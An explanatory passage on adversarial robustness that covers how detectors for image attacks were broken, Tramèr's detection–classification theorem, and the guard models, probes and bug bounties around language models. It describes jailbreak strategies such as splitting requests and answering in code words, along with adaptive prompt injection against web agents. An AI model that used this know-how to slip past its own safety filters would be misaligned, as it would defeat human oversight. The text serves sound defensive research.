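Principal component analysis ranks the directions in which a set of images varies, from most variation to least. Attacked digits differed from clean ones mainly in the lowest-ranked components. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the pixels around the digit, which are almost always exactly black in clean images. The attacks had turned some of them slightly grey. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no black border, so it was not the basic property of adversarial examples that it had appeared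 to be.

The white-box attack treats the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with one extra label, "attacked". Carlini and Wagner defined this label's score to be the highest whenever the detector would flag the image. To succeed, an ordinary attack aimed at a wrong label other than "attacked" must therefore fool both the classifier and the detector.

This failed at first against dropout, which still caught 60% of the attacked images because its measure of uncertainty gave the attack poor gradients to follow. Carlini and Wagner then changed the objective to require the wrong label from many randomly thinned copies of the network, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a working defence. They considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they hadn't completely broken, because fooling it on CIFAR-10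 took changes about five times larger, though people still couldn't see them.

Keeping the detector's weights secret didn't help much. An attacker who had to train a copy on different data beat the extra-label detector 98% of the time on digits, with changes only 4% larger than an undefended network required. Against the dropout detector, the attacker succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% with changes about 15% larger.

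### Why one attack can meet both goals

A detector's score is a function of the same pixel values as the classifier's loss. An attacker who can compute gradients for both can put them into one objective:

max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · s(x + δ) ]

As before, L is the classifier's loss. The detector's score is s, and λ is the weight the attacker puts on avoiding detection. PGD can maximise this combined objective just as it maximises the loss alone.

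The attacker has to fool the classifier and evade the detector within the same perturbation budget, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to adjust, and usually many different changes fool the classifier. The detector catches some of them. To stop this attacker, it would have to catch every one within the budget, and training it on images from a particular attack doesn't ensure that.

Some recent papers include a test of this kind. *USAD* (2026), which describes a detector based on statistical tests, gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector and subtracts the detection statistic from the loss. Its formula weights both terms equally, which may make the attack weaker than one with a carefully chosen λ. *GeoDetect* lets the attacker know the model, the detection score and the rule for setting the threshold. In one of its tests, however, the detector's clean reference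 images differ from those the attacker used to prepare the attack.

### Combining detectors

In tests by He and colleagues, attackers could still fool three detectors combined so that each might catch attacks the others missed. The detectors, all from Carlini and Wagner's list, were the separate classifier on pixels, the one on an inner layer, and kernel density. The combination flagged an image if any of the three did. On CIFAR-10, attackers needed an average L2 distance of 0.11 to fool the undefended classifier and 0.18 to fool the classifier and all three detectors, a change about 60% larger but still invisible.

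A simple linear model may explain why the required change grows so slowly. Suppose fooling the classifier and evading each of the three detectors take four changes of size 0.11, all at right angles to each other. Doing all four at once takes a change of 0.11 × √4 = 0.22, half the sum of the four separate changes. Real networks aren't linear, but attacks on one detector also worked on others, which should reduce the required change further. Images built to evade the pixel classifier also evaded kernel density 96% of the time and the inner-layer classifier 43% of the time. Images built to evade kernel density, the weakest of the three, evaded the others only about a fifth of the time.

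Feature squeezing combines checks that its designers chose to complement each other, but it also failed. Colour reduction gives no useful gradient, so He and colleagues followed the gradients of the other two branches and checked that the result also passed the colour test. The attack succeeded on all of the roughly 100 CIFAR-10 images they tried. The attacked images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, which is less suspicious than the 0.225 average for the unaltered images.

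The average change in this test was 0.601, less than the 0.945 that He and colleagues had reported for colour reduction alone. An image that passes the combined check will usually still fool the classifier after colour reduction, so the earlier attack can't have found the smallest possible change, and colour reduction was weaker than it had seemed.

### A defence that claimed the two goals conflict

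Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to design two tests that no attacked image could pass together. Random noise rarely changes the classifier's answer on a natural photograph, but a deliberate attack can change it in very few steps. Their detector checks each image for both properties. It adds random noise and measures how much the classifier's probabilities change, then attacks the image and counts the steps until the label changes. It rejects the image if the probabilities change too much or the attack takes too many steps.

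An ordinary adversarial example lies just beyond a decision boundary, so noise can easily push it back across, and it fails the noise test. An attacker can avoid this by moving the image further from the boundary, but the detector's own attack then needs more steps to cross the boundary, and the image fails the step test. Yu and colleagues called the two criteria "mutually exclusive".

Yu and colleagues attacked the detector with an objective that had one term for the classifier and three for the tests. On ImageNet, with a large budget of about 26/255, the detector caught at least 49% of attacked images at a 20% false-alarm rate, while feature squeezing caught almost none. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 26%. These claimed rates would be of little use when attacks are rare, and checking a clean image took about five seconds. They acknowledged both problems and did not claim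 that the detector was unbeatable.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) suspected that an attack with four competing terms was hard to optimise, so they used a simpler one. It makes an image that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, then searches between that image and the original for a blend that passes both of the detector's tests. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images.

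Although the tests favour opposite properties, an image can pass both if it is far enough from a boundary to withstand noise and close enough for a short attack to reach it. Every natural photograph that the detector accepts passes both. Yu and colleagues had shown only that their own attack had trouble finding images that do.

Tramèr and colleagues weakened every one of the thirteen defences they tested, nearly all of which had already faced some kind of adaptive attack. A detector with one network per class, each adversarially trained to reject altered images of other classes, held up better than most. On CIFAR-10, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a perturbation budget of 8/255, a stronger attack lowered its robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Even the better version was less robust than an ordinary classifier trained with PGD.

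### A detector from 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, also train their detector on attacks against itself. It works alongside a finished classifier, whose weights stay fixed:

1. Make a copy of the classifier, called the verifier.
2. Alter each training image within a budget of 8/255 so that the classifier gives a chosen wrong label and the verifier loses confidence in the right one.
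3. Train the verifier to give the altered image its original label, while keeping its answers on clean images close to the classifier's.
4. In use, let the classifier choose a label and look up the probability that the verifier gives to the same label. Reject the image if this probability is too low.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each label so that the detector rejects 5% of the clean images that receive that label.

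They tested the detector against attackers with white-box access to both models. Three of the attacks kept to a max-norm budget of 8/255: PGD, which the verifier had trained on; APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size; and AutoAttack followed by further PGD steps aimed at the detector. The fourth was a Carlini–Wagner attack with an L2 budget of 3.0. The numbers below are the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the detector let through:

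| Dataset | Max-norm attacks | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 56–57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% |

Older detectors attacked in the same way let through 97% to 100% of attacks, so the verifier is an improvement, but it still misses more than half of the attacks it was trained to detect. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it misses nearly all the L2 attacks. Part of the reason may be that the L2 budget of 3.0 is large for 32-by-32 colour images, where changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only about 1.7. The same change to a standard 96-by-96 STL-10 image gives a distance of about 5.2, which is more than the budget.

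Most of the benefit comes from adversarial training. In a single comparison on CIFAR-10, removing it raised the share of PGD attacks that got through from 54% to 99.8%. The method's more novel component, which makes the training attacks resemble the target class in the classifier's activations, improved the verifier's clean accuracy but made detection worse. An average of 57% of PGD attacks got through with this component, compared with 51% without it.

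The verifier has also lost some accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, where it scores 85.7% compared with the classifier's 93.4%. Because the classifier still supplies the labels, this loss causes false alarms instead of wrong answers.

### Tramèr's theorem

The verifier detects attacks by doing robust classification. Tramèr (2022) proved a general link between the two tasks in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

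Take an image x with correct label y, and some measure of the distance between images. A detector either returns a label or rejects its input. It is robust on x at distance ε if it returns y for x itself, and either returns y or rejects for every altered image within ε of x. The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything. A classifier can't reject, so to be robust on x at distance ε it must return y for every image within ε of x.

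The theorem states that anyone with a detector that is robust at distance ε on some share of images can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label that the detector gives to that image.
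3. If there is no such image, guess.

To prove that this works, suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε and an attacker has moved x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, it must return the correct label y, because x̂ is within ε of x and the detector never returns a wrong label there.

If the detector rejects x̂, the search in step 2 is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image, x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

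d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts x′, and x′ is within ε of x, so the detector must also label it y. The classifier therefore returns the right answer in both cases, which completes the proof. The classifier is at least as accurate as the detector on clean images, because it copies every label that the detector returns.

Suppose a picture has a single pixel with brightness 100, its correct label is "cat", and the detector is robust up to a distance of 8. The detector returns "cat" from 98 to 102, rejects everything else between 92 and 108, and returns "dog" from 109 upwards. An attacker limited to half the detector's distance moves the pixel to 104, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within 4 of 104, from 100 to 108. The nearest "dog" value, 109, is outside that range, and the only accepted values inside it are 100, 101 and 102, which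 all give "cat".

### The converse, and error-correcting codes

The argument also works in the other direction. We can use a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 to build a detector that is robust at distance ε. The detector runs the classifier on an input x̂ and searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label for x̂.

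Suppose the classifier is robust on x at distance ε/2. The detector accepts the clean image, because every image in its search area gets the label y. Now suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε to produce x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier gives this midpoint the label y, since it is close enough to x. The midpoint also lies in the search area around x̂, so if the classifier gives x̂ any other label, the detector finds the disagreement and rejects x̂.

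Unlike the first construction, this one lowers clean accuracy. The detector rejects every clean image that lies within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy equals the original classifier's robust accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, would become a detector that resists changes of up to 16/255 but correctly labels only 75.28% of clean images.

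Engineers use the same relationship between detecting and correcting errors when they send data over unreliable connections. Suppose a sender represents 0 by the codeword 000 and 1 by the codeword 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets something like 001 or 011, which is neither codeword, and so detects the error. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearest codeword, which works only if noise has flipped a single digit. If 000 has become 011, the receiver wrongly picks 111. This code can detect two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to codewords, attacked images to noisy messages, and the search for a nearby accepted image to choosing the nearest codeword.

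Limits proved for classifiers therefore also apply to detectors, at twice the distance. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, for example, the 19% ceiling on classifiers' robust accuracy against changes of 0.06 also applies to detectors against changes of 0.12.

### What published detectors were claiming

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Suppose a new CIFAR-10 detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, where either rejecting an attacked image or labelling it correctly counts as success. The theorem implies that this detector can be converted into a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% at that distance. An 11-point gain in robust classification would have attracted a lot of attention and scrutiny, but the equivalent claim about a detector could easily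 receive neither.

He then examined 14 published detectors. Many papers gave only a detection rate and a false alarm rate, so he estimated the robust accuracy they implied by subtracting all possible errors from 100%:

robust accuracy ≥ 100% − false alarms − missed attacks − classifier's clean error

On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 4, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had up to 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% clean error. Together these rates imply robust accuracy of at least 56%, which in turn implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2. The best known classifier had 10% at that distance. On digits, the detector's claimed budget was larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace one digit with another within that budget, so no detector could work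 reliably against it.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than the best known one, though none of the papers had claimed such an advance. Feature squeezing implied a robust accuracy of 67% on ImageNet at a distance where the best classifier had 54%, and a 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues implied 75% on CIFAR-10 where the best had 30%. Some of the 12 exceeded the record by much less, such as Yu and colleagues' detector, which implied 7% where the best classifier had 5%.

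Most of these papers had tested only attacks that ignored the detector, but Tramèr treated their results as claims about the strongest possible attack. Some of the papers claimed less than that, but it is the right standard for a security system. Passing the audit doesn't prove that a detector works. One of the two that passed was a statistical detector by Roth and colleagues, whose results implied a classifier with 66% robust accuracy, below the 79% of the best existing classifier. Tramèr and colleagues had circumvented that detector in 2020.

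The same calculation gives a plausible result for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector. On CIFAR-10 it has about 5.6% false alarms, 57.2% missed attacks and 7.0% clean error. These rates imply at least 30% robust accuracy at 8/255, and so a classifier with at least 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is far below the record. The 30% estimate may be too high, because each attack in the test aimed at one preselected wrong label, and a real attacker could try all nine.

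In Pan and Yao's benchmark, plain PGD training with weight averaging gave a small network 50.5% robust accuracy at 8/255 without rejecting any inputs. That network's clean accuracy was 82.4%, whereas the classifier with the verifier still labels at least 87% of clean images correctly. Adding the verifier is therefore another way to trade robustness for clean accuracy.

Results for detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% guaranteed robust accuracy at 4/255 and a detector with 37% at 8/255.

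### Where the theorem stops

The theorem does not limit how much computation the classifier can use. At 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take nine whole-number levels, so the classifier in the proof may have to search about 10²⁹³¹ images. Searching with gradients instead might miss the accepted image that the proof relies on. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast, robust detector where no equally fast, robust classifier exists.

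Tramèr argues that a strong detector would be surprising anyway, because robust classification seems to be limited by data rather than computation. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is in extending that robustness to new images. His method of building a classifier from a detector uses no additional training data. If it produced a record-breaking classifier, extra computation during classification would have reached a level of robustness that years of work on training had not.

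Later theory gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) reported that when attackers and defenders have limited resources, detecting attacks and withstanding them are equivalent for classification, but not for tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as generating text. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, there is an artificial task of this kind for which a defender can withstand attacks but provably can't detect them.

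The paper's October 2026 revision, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, no longer mentions the equivalence in its abstract. It presents a proof, again under cryptographic assumptions, that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. Tramèr's classifier does this kind of extra computation, so a slow classifier that beats the record may be less surprising than he suggested, though the proof doesn't show that extra computation gives the same advantage on photographs.

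The theorem also assumes that the attacker has a distance limit and that the distance obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for stickers and other patches, the size of the single block of pixels that changed, violates this inequality. If an attacker adds two small patches in opposite corners of an image, a single block containing both covers almost the whole image, so the total distance is far more than the sum of the distances for each patch. The theorem doesn't give any bound for guard models either, because jailbreaks have no distance limit.

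The theorem covers detectors that judge one input at a time. A service can also look for suspicious sequences of inputs, since an attacker who probes a black-box model usually sends many similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that two standard query-based attacks never succeeded against its detector. In one of its test settings, the same attacks beat an earlier detector, Blacklight, 35% and 55% of the time. An adaptive attack got past the new detector, but only with so much noise that the paper reports the attack as a failure. Like query limits, this kind of detector does little against transfer-based attacks.

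## Filters placed around a language model

Companies that sell access to language models already run detectors on every conversation. A filter can screen the prompt, the answer, or the model's activations, and Tramèr's theorem sets no limit on any of these. On current evidence, a carefully built filter can make jailbreaks rare and laborious for a narrow set of harms, but simple filters fail against persistent attackers.

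### Perplexity filters

The simplest filter looks for text that nobody would plausibly write. A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it, and for a prompt of T tokens:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A prompt's perplexity is 10 if the model gives each token a probability of 1/10, and 5,000 if it gives each one 1/5,000. The developer measures the usual range of perplexity on harmless prompts and rejects any prompt whose perplexity is far above that range. This catches the suffixes that GCG produces, which are mostly strings of unrelated word fragments.

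A perplexity filter that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short adversarial suffix. If 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 follow 180 tokens with a perplexity of 10, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 19. The filter therefore needs to score short stretches separately, which causes more false alarms on code, tables and rare languages.

The bigger problem is that harmful requests don't have to look odd. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, point out that attacks written by a second language model read like ordinary conversation. An attacker using GCG can add perplexity to the objective, just as attackers on image classifiers added the detector's score to theirs.

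### Guard models and written rules

A guard model classifies what a text means, so fluent wording alone doesn't get past it. The best documented example is the system described by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, at the AI company Anthropic. It has one guard model for prompts and another for answers, both of them fine-tuned language models. The training data comes from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English:

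1. The developer lists restricted and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is on the first list and explaining high-school chemistry is on the second.
2. A model with no refusal training writes questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
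4. A model writes further attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and the developer adds a pool of harmless text.
5. The developer fine-tunes the guard models on all of this.

The list of permitted content is meant to limit false refusals. The developer can cover a new threat by editing the rules and generating new data, without waiting for real attacks.

Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the output filter can't wait for the end. After every token it estimates the probability that the full answer will turn out harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. The training loss compares the estimate at every position with the label y of the whole text:

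L = λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, and L_text is the ordinary next-token training loss, which keeps the guard model from changing too much. At first, pₜ is the current estimate, but Sharma and colleagues gradually replace it during training with the highest estimate so far in the answer, because a system that has stopped an answer can't undo that decision. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, since only one token then supplies a gradient.

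### The first red-teaming test

Sharma and colleagues tested mainly for universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. A jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful to someone without expertise, who would need reliable help with many steps.

They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and told them how the system was built. Participants had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader found in it at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards provides. A report could earn up to $15,000.

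Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and filed 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. The best report contained five answers that matched the unguarded model's detail. Many of the stronger reports relied more on weaknesses in the grader than in the filter. In those reports, participants reworded questions to be nearly harmless or produced long answers that scored points because of their length. One apparent success came from a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

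This version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product. The usually quoted figures are for a later version with smaller guard models, which Sharma and colleagues tested only with automated attacks. According to Anthropic, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. The thousands of hours of human testing are therefore not evidence about the later version. Anthropic also says that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

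### Probes and the second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two kinds of attack that beat the first design. One splits a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. The other gets the model to answer in code words, so that the output filter doesn't detect the harmful content. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another.

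Their first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt and can therefore recognise a code word that the prompt defined. It cost 50% more to run than the two separate filters. To save money, they put a cheap filter in front that sends suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, where a fast model first checks whether a conversation concerns biology.

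The cheapest first stage is a probe, a linear classifier on activations that the model has computed anyway:

pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t from all layers, w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the score into a probability. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate guard model with four billion weights needs about eight billion.

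Training a probe is awkward because the label covers the whole exchange. If a harmful and a harmless conversation start with the same polite opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, z̄ₜ, and weight the loss at each position by:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The temperature τ sets how sharply the weights favour high scores. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with almost no penalty. A high score in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a large loss.

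On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe nearly matched a fine-tuned guard model. The two made fairly different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a second stage, where a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome. About 500 in a million exchanges would end in a refusal.

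A "high-risk flaw" in the table is an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk flaws found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
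| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. The final system uses about 1% as much as the model it protects, according to Anthropic. The drop in refusals is smaller than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%.

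The gain in robustness is likely but not certain. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The target questions and rewards also changed between tests. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third system that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, and outside experts using automated tools later found universal jailbreaks for that system.

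### Wider filters on a more capable model

Those refusal rates apply to filters for a few kinds of weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters, covering cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

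The cybersecurity filter also uses a probe followed by a guard model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs on a benchmark of software exploitation, after an average of 27 turns. That benchmark doesn't test whether someone can evade the filter. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though SC Media notes that the bounty tested an earlier version of the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested the launch version and within a few hours found a jailbreak for single questions about software vulnerabilities. After about two days it had extended the jailbreak to malicious tasks with several tool calls, but not to entire long tasks. The institute warned that these times don't measure how robust the filter is relative to others.

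Amazon researchers soon found another way past the filter and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a retrained filter now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also flags harmless coding requests more often.

Later changes made the filters trigger less often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting the rules with more detailed exceptions and retraining the filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says the filters on the later Fable 5.1 also raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. It also reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

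### Why an imperfect filter can still help

Most of the attacks that broke image detectors used gradients, but someone using a commercial chatbot sees only answers and refusals. Anthropic says that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output, which is plausible while the weights stay private. But Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack beat a detector that read an inner layer, and nothing suggests that a linear probe would better resist an attacker who has the weights.

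Secrecy about the filter itself probably matters less. Sharma and colleagues told their red-teamers the architecture, though they held back some details. Hiding a filter from users also has a downside. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's restrictions on frontier AI development, then made them visible after criticism and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

A company can also respond to repeated attempts. Finding one high-risk flaw in the final system took 198,000 attempts, and an ordinary customer who triggered the filter thousands of times could lose their account long before reaching that number. Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, which is one reason Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Anthropic can then look for attacks that can't be seen in any single request, and add new attacks to the filter's training data.

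Covering only a few harms helps as well. Few people need detailed help with nerve agents, so a filter can block a wide range of related questions without bothering many users. A filter that misses some requests may still stop a project that takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and so a 0.6% chance of getting one at all ten steps. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry, and a universal jailbreak would violate the first assumption completely.

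### Prompts that no outside filter can recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, proves that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can catch every harmful prompt. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that take a set amount of computation to open, even when many machines work in parallel. An attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle. The model has enough computation to open it but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. The paper also proves a similar result for output filters in one setting.

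The result assumes that the filter uses less computation than the model and that secure time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers widely believe. It also shows only that vulnerable models exist. For the attack to work on a real chatbot, the chatbot would have to solve the puzzle and then follow the instruction inside, and even today's much cruder disguises make models much less accurate.

A developer can respond by blocking anything the filter can't read, and Sharma and colleagues trained their input filter to reject attempts to set up a code. This also blocks some harmless requests, and it doesn't work if the disguised message looks like normal text. The theorem doesn't cover probes, because they read the model's activations and can react after the model has decoded the message. The proof doesn't settle whether a probe would recognise the decoded request.

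### Cheap layers on open models

Bayoumi and colleagues tested what a small organisation can do with an open-weight model and no training budget. Their layered defence marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and then has the same model reread its answer in a fresh context and replace it if it looks harmful. The attacker was another language model with up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. The figures are the share of requests on which the attack succeeded:

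| Model and defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Checking the answer provided most of the protection on Qwen, where input protection alone left an attack success rate of 18.3% on the fixed prompts. False refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The refusal test uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would be refused less often than in the test.

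Most of the attacker's gain came from trying again. On a sample of 100 requests to the defended Qwen model, an attacker succeeded on 48 when it could see the replies and on 41 when it could not. Making refusals less informative would therefore help little.

An earlier version of the defence protected only the prompts that a classifier had marked as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's two-stage system has the same weakness, since the second stage checks only what the first stage flags. But its first stage reads the answer as well as the prompt, which gives it more chances to detect an attack.

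These results are weak evidence about specialised guard models, because here a small general model judged its own answers. They do show how much a test with fixed prompts can overstate a filter's effectiveness. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in defences for agents that browse the web. Their attacker used the defence's responses to rewrite a deceptive pop-up for up to ten rounds, and succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Some of the filters received only a screenshot of the page, while the malicious link was in the underlying code. The paper also cites earlier work that bypassed twelve text-based defences.

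## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defence worked much better against a fixed prompt than against an attacker who could try again, and gaps like this are common. Most proposed defences did well in their developers' own tests but failed soon afterwards, so a reader has to judge the test before trusting its result.

### The attacker knows the design

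Security engineers assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only a few secrets, such as an encryption key. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, published in 1883. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies it to machine learning. A defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they received.

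The design of a defence is hard to replace, so a test should assume that the attacker knows it. Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors included an attacker who knew nothing about the detector, but only to show that some detectors failed even against this attacker. Later papers cited the study to justify testing only against such attackers, which Carlini and Wagner now regret, according to Carlini and colleagues.

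### Why every test gives an upper bound

A model's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so testers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. If the attack fools the model on 40 images out of 100, its robust accuracy is at most 60%. The other 60 images may be safe, or the attack may have missed a change that would have worked.

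Running several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy if the tester counts an image as a failure when any attack succeeds on it. Suppose that, out of 100 images, one attack fools the model on images 1 to 40 and another on images 31 to 60. Separately, the attacks leave accuracy at 60% and 70%. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image, so robust accuracy is at most 40%.

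Random testing is a poor substitute for testing against an attacker who knows the defence. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for such inputs deliberately. The defence's inventors are usually best placed to do the same search, but they want the defence to work and may not search as hard as an attacker would.

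### Gradients that lead nowhere

PGD follows the gradient of the loss. A defence can make that gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, so PGD fails and the model looks robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem and described three forms of it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

Thermometer encoding is an example of the first form, shattered gradients. It replaces each brightness value with a row of digits that record which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A rise to 0.67 leaves the code unchanged, so the slope is zero and PGD gets no information about how to change the pixel. But a rise from 0.68 to 0.711, within a budget of 8/255, changes a digit and may help to change the label. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's answer and a smooth approximation to compute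 slopes, which were good enough to guide the attack.

The second form comes from randomness. If a defence resizes each image at random, the slope for one size is a poor predictor of the slope for another, so the attacker has to average over many sizes. The third form affects defences that process an image through a long series of steps, over which the slopes shrink towards zero or become extremely large. The attacker can again replace those steps with something simpler when computing slopes.

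Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table sets some of the results beside the original ones, two of which come from RobustML, a website that lists defences with their authors' claims:

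| Defence | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 51% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 46% | 47% |

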